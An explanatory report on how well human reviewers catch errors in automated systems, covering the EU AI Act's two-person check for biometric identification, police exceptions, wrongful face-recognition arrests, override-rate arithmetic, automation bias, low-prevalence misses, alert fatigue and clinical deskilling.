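In *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors*, Douglass and colleagues (2018) assigned 43 pairs of nurses to a single or a double check in a simulated emergency and planted two errors. One was a wrong vial, which 54% noticed with a single check and 100% with a double check. The other was a dose that didn't fit the patient's weight, which 9% noticed with a single check and 33% with a double check. The second difference could be due to chance in such a small trial.

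The second nurse helped, but two people together still missed the wrong dose most of the time. They could check the vial by reading its label, but checking the dose meant redoing a calculation. Comparing two strangers' faces seems closer to checking the dose, since there is no label to read.

Results from real wards are less encouraging. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2020) reviewed 13 studies and found insufficient evidence that a double check leads to fewer errors than a single one. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook et al., 2021) suggests why. Observers watched nurses give more than 5,000 doses to children in hospital. The nurses nearly always did the second check when the rules required it, but rarely did it independently. Usually the second nurse already knew what the first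 had concluded, and such checks were no better than a single check.

This was an observational study, so nurses may have been more careful with riskier drugs, which would have hidden some of the benefit. Still, it shows that a hospital can follow a two-person rule almost perfectly and get very little from it. Similarly, a stadium's log with two names on every alert would not show that the second check was useful.

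### The exception for police and border authorities

The two-person requirement does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. Only the law can lift the requirement, so a police commander can't waive the second check just because the night shift is short of staff. The exception also doesn't cover a stadium that keeps out its own banned visitors, because the Act defines law enforcement as work done by public authorities or on their behalf.

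Where the exception applies, Article 14(5) drops the requirement for separate verification altogether, rather than reducing the number of reviewers from two to one. Under the general duties, the authority must still assign trained people who can understand and override the system, but those duties don't clearly require anyone to confirm each match.

It is hard to tell which countries use the exception. According to Biometric Update's *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition*, Italy's new decree on police biometrics requires constant oversight by trained staff and limits live searches in public spaces to preventing specific threats or finding missing people. The report doesn't mention the two-person check. AESIA's guide to human oversight repeats the exception without naming any Spanish law that uses it.

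Ireland's parliament has been debating a bill that would let the police search recorded footage with facial recognition. Critics complained that the bill lacks the AI Act's safeguards, according to Biometric Update's *Irish regulators clash over legal terms in bill on police use*, and the justice minister, Jim O'Callaghan, replied that the Act applies directly whatever the Irish parliament does. If so, the two-person check would still apply if the Irish law didn't mention it, because no law would have declared it disproportionate.

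The bill could also weaken the check by introducing the term "biometric analysis", which O'Callaghan described as filtering information without comparing it with a biometric database. Article 14(5) doesn't apply to such work, so the police would need no exception from it. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, sorting the faces in footage from one crime scene is similarly not remote identification unless the police match them against an outside database.

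### What still limits the police

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned the police from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places, with three exceptions. *EU biometric data regulation* (Kindt, 2025) summarises these as targeted searches for victims or missing people, serious threats to life or threats of terrorist attacks, and searches for suspects in certain serious crimes. The exceptions apply only in member states whose law allows them. The ban does not cover other public bodies or private companies, so a stadium's use of live biometric identification is high-risk but not prohibited, provided other law permits it.

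For each live use, the police need prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority. In an urgent case they may start without it but must apply within 24 hours (AI Act, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya). If the court or authority refuses, they must stop and delete the data from that use, including the results. The preamble adds that no decision with an adverse legal effect on a person should be based solely on the system's output (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 35 Authorisation obligation*).

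Article 26(10) governs later searches of recorded material. The European Commission's *Article 26* page says the police need authorisation from a court or a similar authority to search for a particular suspect or convicted offender in an investigation, and must request it beforehand or within 48 hours. They may not search footage without a link to an offence, a threat, criminal proceedings or a missing person, so they couldn't run everyone filmed in a city centre over a weekend through a database to look for matches. They must also document each use and submit annual reports.

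The "initial identification" of a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence needs no authorisation. The Commission's draft guidelines distinguish establishing who a person is from establishing where he is. After a stabbing, for example, detectives may compare a clear image of the attacker with police databases without asking a judge. Once they know his name, they need authorisation to trace his movements through train station footage.

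Article 26(10) also prohibits the police from basing a decision with an adverse legal effect solely on the output of a later search. The word "solely" raises the same problem as in Article 22 of the GDPR, because it is unclear whether the prohibition still applies if an officer glances at the match before ordering an arrest. The Commission describes this prohibition as additional to Article 14 and suggests further analysis, such as checking whether the suspect was somewhere else at the time. This is more demanding than looking at the same two photographs again, and probably more useful.

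### An arrest in Southampton

Such an error affected Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer from Southampton, in January 2026. Biometric Update reports that a search of recorded images wrongly linked him to a burglary suspect in Milton Keynes, more than 100 kilometres away. Police handcuffed him and held him for nearly ten hours. Thames Valley Police said its officers had made their own visual assessment before the arrest, and also acknowledged in writing that bias in the software might have contributed. Choudhury is claiming damages from that force and from the Hampshire force, which made the arrest.

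Human reviewers may not correct ethnic bias in face-recognition software. People are on average worse at telling apart faces from ethnic groups they see less often, and some software also makes more errors for some groups. A reviewer may therefore find the software's mistakes especially convincing. A second reviewer with a similar background could have the same difficulty, which would make the two more likely to err on the same cases.

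The AI Act doesn't apply to British police, and it would give only limited protection in a similar case in the EU. The search would probably count as initial identification, so no judge would have to authorise it. If national law had also waived the two-person check, the main remaining safeguard would be the bar on decisions based solely on the system's output. The police could argue that their visual assessment satisfied it. They could have tested the match against something other than Choudhury's face by phoning to find out where he had been that day.

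Live searches can go wrong in the same way. In February 2024, according to Biometric Update, London's system wrongly matched Shaun Thompson to a watchlist photograph of his brother. Police stopped him for questioning, and when he refused to give his fingerprints, they warned that they might arrest him. He and a campaigner challenged the Metropolitan Police's policy in the High Court. The court dismissed the case in April 2026 because it found that the revised policy sufficiently constrained the use of the technology.

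### Whether police should need a second reviewer

Speed is a serious argument for the exception. If a camera identifies an abducted child at a station, the child's train may leave before a second officer has checked the image. A second check would also lose some true matches. At the rates assumed earlier, the first reviewer confirms 90 of every 100, and a second independent reviewer would reject nine of those 90. This hardly matters when the person missed is a banned football fan, but people could die if it is an armed attacker. Border authorities can also argue that interviewing a traveller and examining her documents are better ways to resolve a doubtful match than looking at the photograph again.

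However, the police can do far more harm with a wrong match than a stadium can. It would be odd to require two people to confirm a match before a venue asks a visitor to leave, but only one before the police arrest him. The preamble justifies the second check by the consequences for the person, and that reason applies most strongly to the authorities that may be exempt. The burden is also modest, because the two reviewers can work in different places and the software can log their answers. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, quoted in Biometric Update's report on Italy, has warned of "how quickly measures framed as exceptional can start to feel routine".

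The need for speed justifies skipping the second check in some live searches, but hardly ever in searches of recorded footage. A legislature could waive the check when the police are looking for a missing child or an attacker on the move, and keep it for burglaries, where a second officer has time to compare the photographs before anyone makes an arrest.

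## How well human reviewers catch a system's errors

The GDPR and the AI Act both rely on the idea that a capable person who checks a machine's output will improve it. This is true only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce. A loan officer introduces an error whenever they overrule a correct recommendation, and because most recommendations are correct, the officer has many more chances to introduce errors than to correct them.

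### Review as a detection task

Suppose the bank's model makes 10,000 recommendations, of which 500 are wrong, and officers reject 60% of the wrong ones and 10% of the correct ones. They remove 300 errors but add 950 by rejecting correct recommendations (10% of 9,500), so the bank ends up with 1,150 wrong decisions instead of 500.

To find the point where review does no net harm, let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false override rate. For each output, reviewers remove *e·c* errors on average and add (1 − *e*)·*f*. These are equal when

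f = c·e / (1 − e)

With *c* at 60% and *e* at 5%, the break-even false override rate is about 3.2%. The officers can wrongly reject up to 300 of the 9,500 correct recommendations before their review causes more errors than it corrects.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Break-even false override rate, if reviewers catch 60% of errors |
|---|---|
| 20% | 15% |
| 5% | 3.2% |
| 1% | 0.6% |

As a model becomes more accurate, its reviewers must wrongly reject fewer of its correct recommendations, or they may add more errors than they remove. If a bank's model errs in 5% of 10,000 cases, officers who catch 60% of its errors and wrongly reject 2% of its correct recommendations remove 300 errors and add 190. If the bank then buys a model that errs in only 1% of cases, the same officers remove 60 errors and add 198.

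The calculation assumes that rejecting a wrong output produces a right decision. That is true of a yes-or-no decision, but not if the officer also has to choose the size of the loan. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), when people rejected a wrong AI suggestion on questions where the AI had low confidence, they answered correctly only 28.9% of the time.

It also assumes that all errors are equally bad. If each error the officers remove would have done a little over three times as much harm as each one they add, their overrides prevent as much harm as they cause even at the 10% false override rate. An applicant who is wrongly refused can lose her flat, while a wrongful approval may cost the bank a few thousand euros, so this is plausible. Someone also has to know which recommendations were wrong. The bank eventually finds out which borrowers default, but never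 which refused applicants would have repaid.

The example also treats the two rates as separate, but in practice they tend to move together. An officer who becomes more suspicious will reject more wrong outputs and more correct ones. Signal detection theory therefore distinguishes between how well reviewers can tell right outputs from wrong ones and how readily they reject outputs in general. In the standard version of the theory, every output arouses some suspicion, wrong ones arouse more on average, and reviewers reject any output that arouses more suspicion than their personal limit. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to people who receive AI advice.

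Under that theory, the officers who reject 60% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the correct ones could do slightly better than the model alone by raising their limit. At the best possible setting, they would reject about 12.5% of the wrong outputs and 0.4% of the correct ones. That would remove about 63 errors and add 34, leaving the bank with about 471 wrong decisions instead of 500. Telling these officers to overrule the model less would therefore stop the harm, but to reduce errors much further, they would need to get better at telling which recommendations are wrong.

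### Professionals who oversee a discriminatory model

The experiment closest to the bank's situation comes from the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to play applicants. The applicants added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. They also received a small loan in a game that tripled the money and let them decide how much to pay back.

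The researchers then trained models to predict how well an applicant would do at the sums or how much they would repay. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose between two applicants 12 times. They earned more if an applicant they had chosen did well. About a third saw no recommendations, a third saw recommendations from a fair model, and a third saw them from a generic model. The researchers told the third group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

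Despite the warning, they were as likely to follow the advice as the people with the fair model. Professionals who worked alone had slightly favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair model and became a preference for men with the generic model. The generic model also led professionals to discriminate against Italians, while the fair model did not remove the nationality bias.

The professionals often didn't follow the model's recommendations. Even when one applicant had a clearly higher overall grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Yet the model's weak influence was enough to reverse the direction of the gender discrimination. A model that changes one decision in 20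 can still disadvantage many women if the bank makes thousands of decisions.

The experiment does not show how often participants caught errors, because the researchers did not label individual recommendations as right or wrong. The payment scheme also gave participants a financial reason to ignore the warning. This is arguably realistic, since banks reward officers for loans that perform well. It was less realistic that participants could not phone applicants or look at payslips. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination, and the results support at least that conclusion.

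### Forty clinicians and 200 knees

Human review did much better in a medical experiment reported in *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2023). Forty clinicians from 20 Chinese hospitals judged from 200 knee MRI scans whether a ligament was torn. Each read all the scans twice, at least two weeks apart, once with an AI's diagnosis and once without. The order of the two readings was random.

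With the AI, the clinicians' accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%, and the average reading time fell from 14 seconds to about nine. Each of the 8,000 assisted readings has an unassisted counterpart by the same person, so the published figures also allow a calculation of how the clinicians did when the AI was right and when it was wrong:

| | Clinicians alone | Clinicians with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was right | 88% | 99% |
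| Correct when the AI was wrong | 77% | 67% |

The clinicians therefore had a catch rate of about 67% and a false override rate of about 0.7%. The AI was wrong in roughly 9% of readings, so the break-even false override rate was nearly 7%, far above the clinicians' rate. The clinicians and the AI did better together than either did alone.

But the AI's wrong diagnoses did mislead clinicians. In 132 readings, a clinician who had been right without the AI gave a wrong answer after seeing the AI's wrong one. On this basis, Wang and colleagues attribute 45.5% of all mistakes in the assisted round to automation bias. That figure is probably too high, because people don't always give the same answer twice. In about 64 readings, clinicians corrected their own earlier mistake even though the AI was wrong.

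The researchers had warned the clinicians beforehand that the AI was unreliable when it showed low confidence, but they still made more mistakes in those cases. None of the 20 clinicians interviewed accepted that the AI had misled them. Specialists were less easily misled than general orthopaedic clinicians, who also had the most to gain from the AI.

These results come from a laboratory, where clinicians read one scan after another for a single injury and no patient depended on the answer. Two of the researchers also worked for a medical AI company. The contrast with the JRC experiment is still plausible, because a clinician can check the AI's diagnosis against the scan, while the professionals in the JRC experiment had only a few facts about a stranger, all of which the model or its designers already had.

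### The average over hundreds of experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of more than 100 experimental studies. It measured differences with Hedges' *g*, the gap between two groups' average performance divided by the typical spread within the groups. By convention, a *g* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

People who worked with an AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). Working together brought gains when the humans were better than the AI and losses when the AI was better. In *Humanwashing*, a critique of the phrase "human in the loop", Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) point out that tasks that involved creating something showed gains, while the losses came in decision tasks, a category that includes assessing loan applications.

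The same team's follow-up, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers only generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The first figure comes from 420 papers, but the second comes from only 54 experiments because most researchers never test the AI by itself. Without the outliers, the second figure shrinks to −0.20. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check.

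In the 2026 analysis, people gained most from an AI that was better than they were, so a better model still helps them. They don't get its full benefit because they overrule it too often when it is right or follow it too often when it is wrong. Wilson and colleagues go too far when they infer from the 2024 results that better models may lead to poorer outcomes.

On this evidence, if the bank's model is more accurate than its officers, letting them decide with the model's advice will probably produce more errors than letting the model decide alone. This isn't a complete argument against using the officers, because average performance doesn't show who bears the errors, and an officer at a real bank can find out things that no experiment gave its participants.

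### A job centre and a hotline

Field evidence is harder to interpret, because agencies rarely know which outputs were wrong. Poland's employment offices began in 2014 to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Software calculated the profile from a questionnaire. Clerks could change it, and their handbook explained that the software recorded every change. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015), a report for the digital rights group Panoptykon Foundation, found that clerks changed the profile in fewer than one case in a hundred.

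Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child maltreatment the county should investigate, and a tool shows them a risk score for each report. For a time, the tool miscalculated some of the inputs and displayed wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow the tool when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it.

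A likely reason is that staff could check the facts elsewhere. The faulty inputs concerned families' earlier contact with child welfare, and *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* notes in its summary of the study that staff could look up the correct information in other data systems. Similarly, a loan officer with access to an applicant's bank statements could discover that the model had counted a repaid loan as an open debt.

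The hotline study shows that staff can respond to errors without knowing that a fault exists. It doesn't show that they caught most errors, because staff who were less likely to follow wrong scores could still have accepted many of them. A score counted as wrong if it differed from the one the tool should have calculated, regardless of whether the child was in danger.

Nobody has counted how many of the Polish profiles were wrong, so we can't conclude that the clerks were worse at catching errors than the hotline staff. The evidence against the clerks is mostly that they rarely changed a profile and were under pressure to leave it alone. That pressure is worrying in itself, but the low rate of changes could also mean that few profiles needed changing.

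### Why a low override rate proves nothing

The share of outputs that reviewers override is *e·c* + (1 − *e*)·*f*, so it depends on the model's error rate as well as on both of the reviewers' rates. Two banks can have the same override rate for completely different reasons:

| Of 10,000 recommendations | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 200 | 2,000 |
| Wrong ones that officers reject | 200 | 100 |
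| Correct ones that officers reject | 0 | 100 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 0 | 2,000 |

Bank A's officers make no mistakes, while Bank B's provide no benefit. A high override rate doesn't show that review works either. The officers in the first example overrode 12.5% of recommendations and more than doubled the number of errors.

People can also contribute a lot while rarely overriding a system. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered quiz questions with AI teammates, and only 7.7% of their final answers differed from both of the answers the AIs proposed. The teams got 81.7% right, compared with slightly more than a third for people alone and a little over half for an AI picked at random. Much of the human contribution was choosing between the AIs' answers, which doesn't count as an override.

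Agreement is also ambiguous in a single case. An officer may approve a refusal because he read the file and reached the same conclusion, or because he clicked "approve" without reading it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that researchers can infer reliance on the AI only if the person's first judgment was recorded and differed from the AI's advice. A person who then abandons a correct answer for the AI's wrong one has over-relied on the AI, while one who keeps a wrong answer despite correct advice has relied too much on himself.

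A low override rate is therefore a reason for a regulator to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the review is a sham or that the model is accurate.

### Why reviewers let errors through

Automation bias is the best-known reason that reviewers miss errors. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on algorithmic advice in hiring, uses a definition that covers two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, a reviewer overlooks a problem because the software did not flag it. In a commission error, the reviewer follows a wrong recommendation despite other evidence against it. *Check the box!*, another study of hiring, found that the quality of people's decisions depended on how intensively they verified the AI's output.

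The bank can test for automation bias by giving officers the same files with and without the score. If they spot an error without the score but miss it with the score, the score is misleading them. The knee experiment made this comparison. Clinicians who saw the system's output caught 67% of its errors, while unaided clinicians answered 77% correctly, which roughly indicates the size of the effect. The effect can be larger. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* reports that participants adopted the AI's suggestion in 77% of cases when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. The AI had low confidence on these questions, so the cases were particularly hard to sort out.

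Some reviewers accept a system's advice when it fits their prejudices and reject it otherwise. They may overrule the system often and still make discrimination worse. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested this in the Netherlands. In an experiment with 904 people, participants followed advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The pattern did not appear among 1,345 civil servants, whom the researchers surveyed shortly after a scandal over discriminatory checks on childcare benefits, which may have made the officials more cautious.

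The JRC experiment gives mixed support. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals overrode the fair model to suit their own preferences and followed the generic model more when its recommendations matched those preferences. Their regressions, however, show that personal preferences affected choices equally whether the professionals used the fair model, the generic model or no model.

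Fear of blame works differently, because the officer may know that the model is wrong and still follow it. Suppose he thinks there is a 70% chance that a refusal is mistaken. If his manager treats a bad override as three times as serious as a bad refusal that followed the score, his expected penalty is 0.9 for overriding and 0.7 for following the score, so he follows it. At a bank, this imbalance arises almost by itself, because an approved borrower's default appears in the accounts next to the officer's name, while the bank never sees the repayments a rejected applicant would have made.

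There is little direct evidence for this. The Polish handbook and the trainer's warnings are consistent with the explanation. The 13 JRC participants who took part in follow-up interviews did not express willingness to challenge their company's guidelines, though that could reflect loyalty as much as fear.

The last cause is a lack of information. An officer who sees only the model's inputs can't discover errors in them without another source, which the hotline staff had. Participants in the JRC interviews also complained that they never learned whether their decisions had turned out well, so they couldn't tell when to trust their own judgment over the model's.

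### Judging the case before seeing the output

One remedy is to have reviewers decide before they see the score, so it can't sway that decision. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 people, along with two other designs that delayed the AI's suggestion or showed it only on request. Together, the three designs reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, which matters if the bank wants its officers to keep using them properly.

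Deciding before seeing the system's answer can also make people stubborn. Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with the help of an AI. Those who had to commit to a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. In the detection model, this means that both the catch rate and the false override rate went up.

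Berger and colleagues propose a way around this. One person and the AI judge each case independently. If they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's answer; otherwise their shared answer stands. Berger and colleagues compared this method with ordinary AI advice by reanalysing ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgments, on subjects from skin cancer to the risk that an offender would be rearrested.

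The independent procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall, because people who disagreed with the AI mostly kept their own answer after learning the AI's. They adopted the AI's answer in only 34% of the cases in which it was right, and rejected it in 80% of those in which it was wrong. The tiebreaker sided with the AI in 71% of cases when it was right, but rejected its answer in only 47% when it was wrong.

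Applied to 100 average cases from these datasets, in which the AI was right and the person disagreed in 21 and the AI was wrong and the person disagreed in 13, the rates give roughly this result:

| Procedure | Wrong AI answers rejected | Correct AI answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One person makes the final decision after seeing the AI's answer | 10 | 14 |
| A second person breaks the tie without seeing it | 6 | 6 |

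The tiebreaker makes the procedure more accurate by rejecting fewer correct answers, but it also catches fewer of the AI's errors. The bank should prefer the more accurate procedure if the AI's errors are scattered and ordinary, but if they fall mainly on one group of applicants, it might reasonably accept a less accurate procedure that catches more of them. Article 14 of the AI Act aims to reduce risks to fundamental rights, and higher average accuracy doesn't necessarily do that.

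The procedure also takes extra time, because the first person and the AI disagreed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. With 200 applications a day, the bank would need between 44 and 98 second readings. It could give these to its most experienced officers, since weak performers did 17 points better with a strong tiebreaker than with AI advice, but about one point worse with a weak one. However, Berger and colleagues only simulated the procedure, by combining answers that people had given separately.

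### Hiding bad advice, changing the screen and changing the pay

The bank could also hide the model's output only when it is likely to mislead. Wang and colleagues found a range of AI outputs, covering 16 of the 200 knee scans, in which clinicians were more likely to be misled than corrected. They estimated that hiding the AI's diagnosis for those scans would cut misled readings by 41.7% and corrected readings by only 3.2%. Total mistakes would fall by just 8.6%, from 290 to 265. The researchers simulated this on the same readings they had used to find the range, so real gains would probably be smaller.

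*Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, another simulation, found that hiding advice helped when the human reviewer performed better than the model, but showing all of it was preferable when the model performed better. To choose between them, a bank would have to know how accurate its officers are without the model, and few employers measure this.

An easier change is to show reviewers several ratings instead of one overall score. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a hiring study in which people made better use of AI ratings when each factor was rated separately. An officer who sees separate ratings for income, debts and payment history can notice that only the debts look odd. In *AutoAnalysis*, people and AI also did better together when they handled different parts of the task. This result came from comparing different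 experiments, so other differences between them might explain it.

Changing how reviewers are paid can also help. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) attributes over-reliance partly to how people are rewarded. In its experiment with 180 participants, a different payment scheme significantly reduced over-reliance. The article also warns that badly designed incentives can make decisions worse, as a bonus for every override probably would.

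There is less evidence on remedies than the number of recommendations suggests. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, which maps existing reviews of the subject, found that these reviews mostly recommend countermeasures, including training and human oversight itself, without assessing how well they work. Reminding reviewers that they are responsible for the final decision didn't help in the hiring study that BrainFacts describes, though employers may find this measure especially attractive because it costs nothing.

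## What happens to review when decisions are many and fast

Suppose the bank moves all its lending online and makes 20,000 decisions a day. Its ten reviewers each work seven hours a day. If they check every decision, they have 12.6 seconds for each. To spend five minutes on each decision, the bank would need about 238 reviewers.

### What fits into 12.6 seconds

Most people can read about 50 words in 12.6 seconds. A loan file contains an application form, payslips, bank statements and the credit agency's entries. An officer checking a refusal has to compare them to see whether the income on the form matches the payslips and whether the debts are still open. In 12.6 seconds, the officer can confirm that the score is below the threshold, but the software has already checked that.

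People who make such decisions for a living take much longer. Baer and Schnall (2021), in *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue*, analysed the work of 30 credit officers at a large bank, who decided whether businesses in difficulty could repay their loans on easier terms. Each officer handled an average of 46 requests a day, or about nine minutes per request in a seven-hour day. Even the highest daily total, 134 requests, would allow three minutes each. A new consumer loan may be simpler to assess than a business loan in trouble, but that probably doesn't explain a 40-fold difference in time.

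### Tired and inattentive reviewers

The same officers had a 36% chance of approving a typical request before 11 a.m. and about a 32% chance between noon and 2 p.m. The approval rate recovered later in the afternoon and fell again after 5 p.m. Baer and Schnall attribute this to decision fatigue, the idea that people who have made many hard decisions choose the easiest option, which here was to reject the request. They estimate that the bank would have collected about $509,000 more on that month's requests if its officers had decided all day as they did before 11 a.m.

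A stricter test, *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025), found no sign of decision fatigue among nurses on a Swedish medical advice line. The researchers fixed their hypotheses before the main analysis. They compared nurses late in a morning shift with colleagues who had just started the afternoon shift and were taking calls at the same time. They also compared calls before and after breaks. In every main test, the data favoured no effect over the predicted effect by a factor of more than 22.

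The nurses' study did not compare times of day, because different patients call at different times. The bank's customers could also differ by time of day. Baer and Schnall adjusted for loan size, credit rating and several other factors, but the bank's log didn't show when officers took breaks or what else they were doing. Their result is therefore weak evidence that tiredness changes loan decisions.

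There is better evidence that people get worse at watching for something that seldom happens. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved around a dial in small steps and report its occasional double steps. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of such research, recounts that people reliably missed more of these after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging them to pay attention had no effect. In more demanding tasks, the decline can begin after only five minutes, according to *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time*.

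Psychologists still disagree about the cause. Observers may become less able to tell signals from everything else, become more reluctant to report a signal they aren't sure of, or stop looking. The cause matters to the bank because a manager can tell reluctant officers to speak up, but officers who have stopped looking need a break or a different task. A manager who watches a chart of refusals all day is in much the same position as Mackworth's observers.

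### When almost everything is correct

A good model makes errors rare, and people tend to miss rare things even when they aren't tired. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If 200 of the bank's 20,000 decisions are wrong and its reviewers behaved the same way, they would miss 60 errors, compared with 14 at the 7% rate. Reviewing loan files is a different task from searching images, so these numbers only illustrate how large the effect could be.

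*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People became much more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare (*g* = −1.80), but not reliably worse at telling targets from other things. Professionals such as radiologists showed no clear advantage over novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which suggests that the true effect is somewhat smaller than the pooled average.

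It is sensible for reviewers to be somewhat reluctant to reject an accurate model's outputs. But this means that the few applicants wrongly refused at a bank with a good model are less likely to have the error corrected than those wrongly refused at a bank with a poor one.

Inattention may also explain some of the misses. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared searches in which 10% or 50% of cases contained a target. They conclude, as their title states, that *low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*.

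In the pooled experiments, people became even more reluctant if they learned after each case whether they had been right, presumably because they were repeatedly told that nothing was wrong. Caruso and colleagues cite a face-matching experiment in which the effect appeared only with feedback. Loan officers and control-room operators rarely get immediate feedback, so the laboratory results may overstate the problem for them.

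Feedback can help if the bank also adds test files with known errors, so that officers encounter errors more often. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) mixed known targets into a search for rare letters and told participants afterwards how they had done. Participants missed fewer real targets, but the benefit for each letter depended on how often it had appeared in the test cases. If a bank's test files contain only one kind of error, such as another person's missed payments, officers may therefore check names carefully and still overlook an incorrect rent figure.

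Other remedies have done worse. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier experiments that tested seven remedies, including slower responses and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also produced more false alarms. The result for pairs is discouraging for the AI Act's two-person check, although those pairs worked together and the Act requires separate verification.

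### Too many warnings

The bank could have software warn officers about suspicious files, but frequent warnings can wear reviewers out. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) used the records of 112 primary care clinicians to test whether clinicians ignore alerts because they have too much to process or because they have seen the same alert too often. With each additional reminder during a patient's visit, clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats. A heavy workload by itself made no clear difference.

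This was an observational study, and ignoring a repeated reminder is often right. The danger is that staff stop distinguishing the reminders they can safely ignore from those they can't. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts from patient monitors, and 30 of them reported mainly negative effects. Frequent false alarms led nurses to ignore warnings, including some that could have meant a patient was getting worse, and in some cases staff switched the alarms off.

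Timing also affects how people respond to alerts. In hospital interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared as soon as they opened a patient's file, because they had opened it for another reason. A loan officer would probably do the same with a warning that covers the application before he has read it. At the stadium in the earlier example, about 100 of an evening's 110 alerts are false, so operators can reasonably expect the next one to be false too.

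### Whether people forget how to do the work

Reviewers may also lose the skill they need to catch errors if a system does most of the work. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined how doctors who regularly used such a system performed without it.

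*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648), a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

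The researchers did not assign examinations to the two periods at random, so differences in patients or season may have affected the results. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Workload is one alternative explanation, because the centres' total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382.

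A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The seven less experienced doctors did better with AI, but after adjustment for patient differences, they returned to their earlier level when they stopped using it.

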